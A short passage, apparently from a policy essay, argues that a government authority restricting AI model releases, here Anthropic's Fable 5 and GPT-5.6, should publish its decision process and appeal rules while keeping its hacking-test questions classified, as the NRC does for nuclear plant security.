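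The published record also does not show whether the restrictions made anyone safer. It is unclear whether Anthropic repaired a serious weakness during those 18 days or the government was worried about a trick that worked on every competing model too. It is also unclear whether officials held GPT-5.6 to the same standard as Fable 5. Outsiders cannot count the wrongful approvals and refusals of an authority that publishes neither its decisions nor its tests.

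Some of this should be kept secret, because a published list of hacking tests could guide attackers, and developers could train their models to pass the tests. But the government could keep the test questions classified and still publish who decides, how long they have, what kinds of danger justify a restriction and how a company can appeal. The NRC does something similar, withholding the details of how guards protect a nuclear plant while publishing the rules for licensing one.
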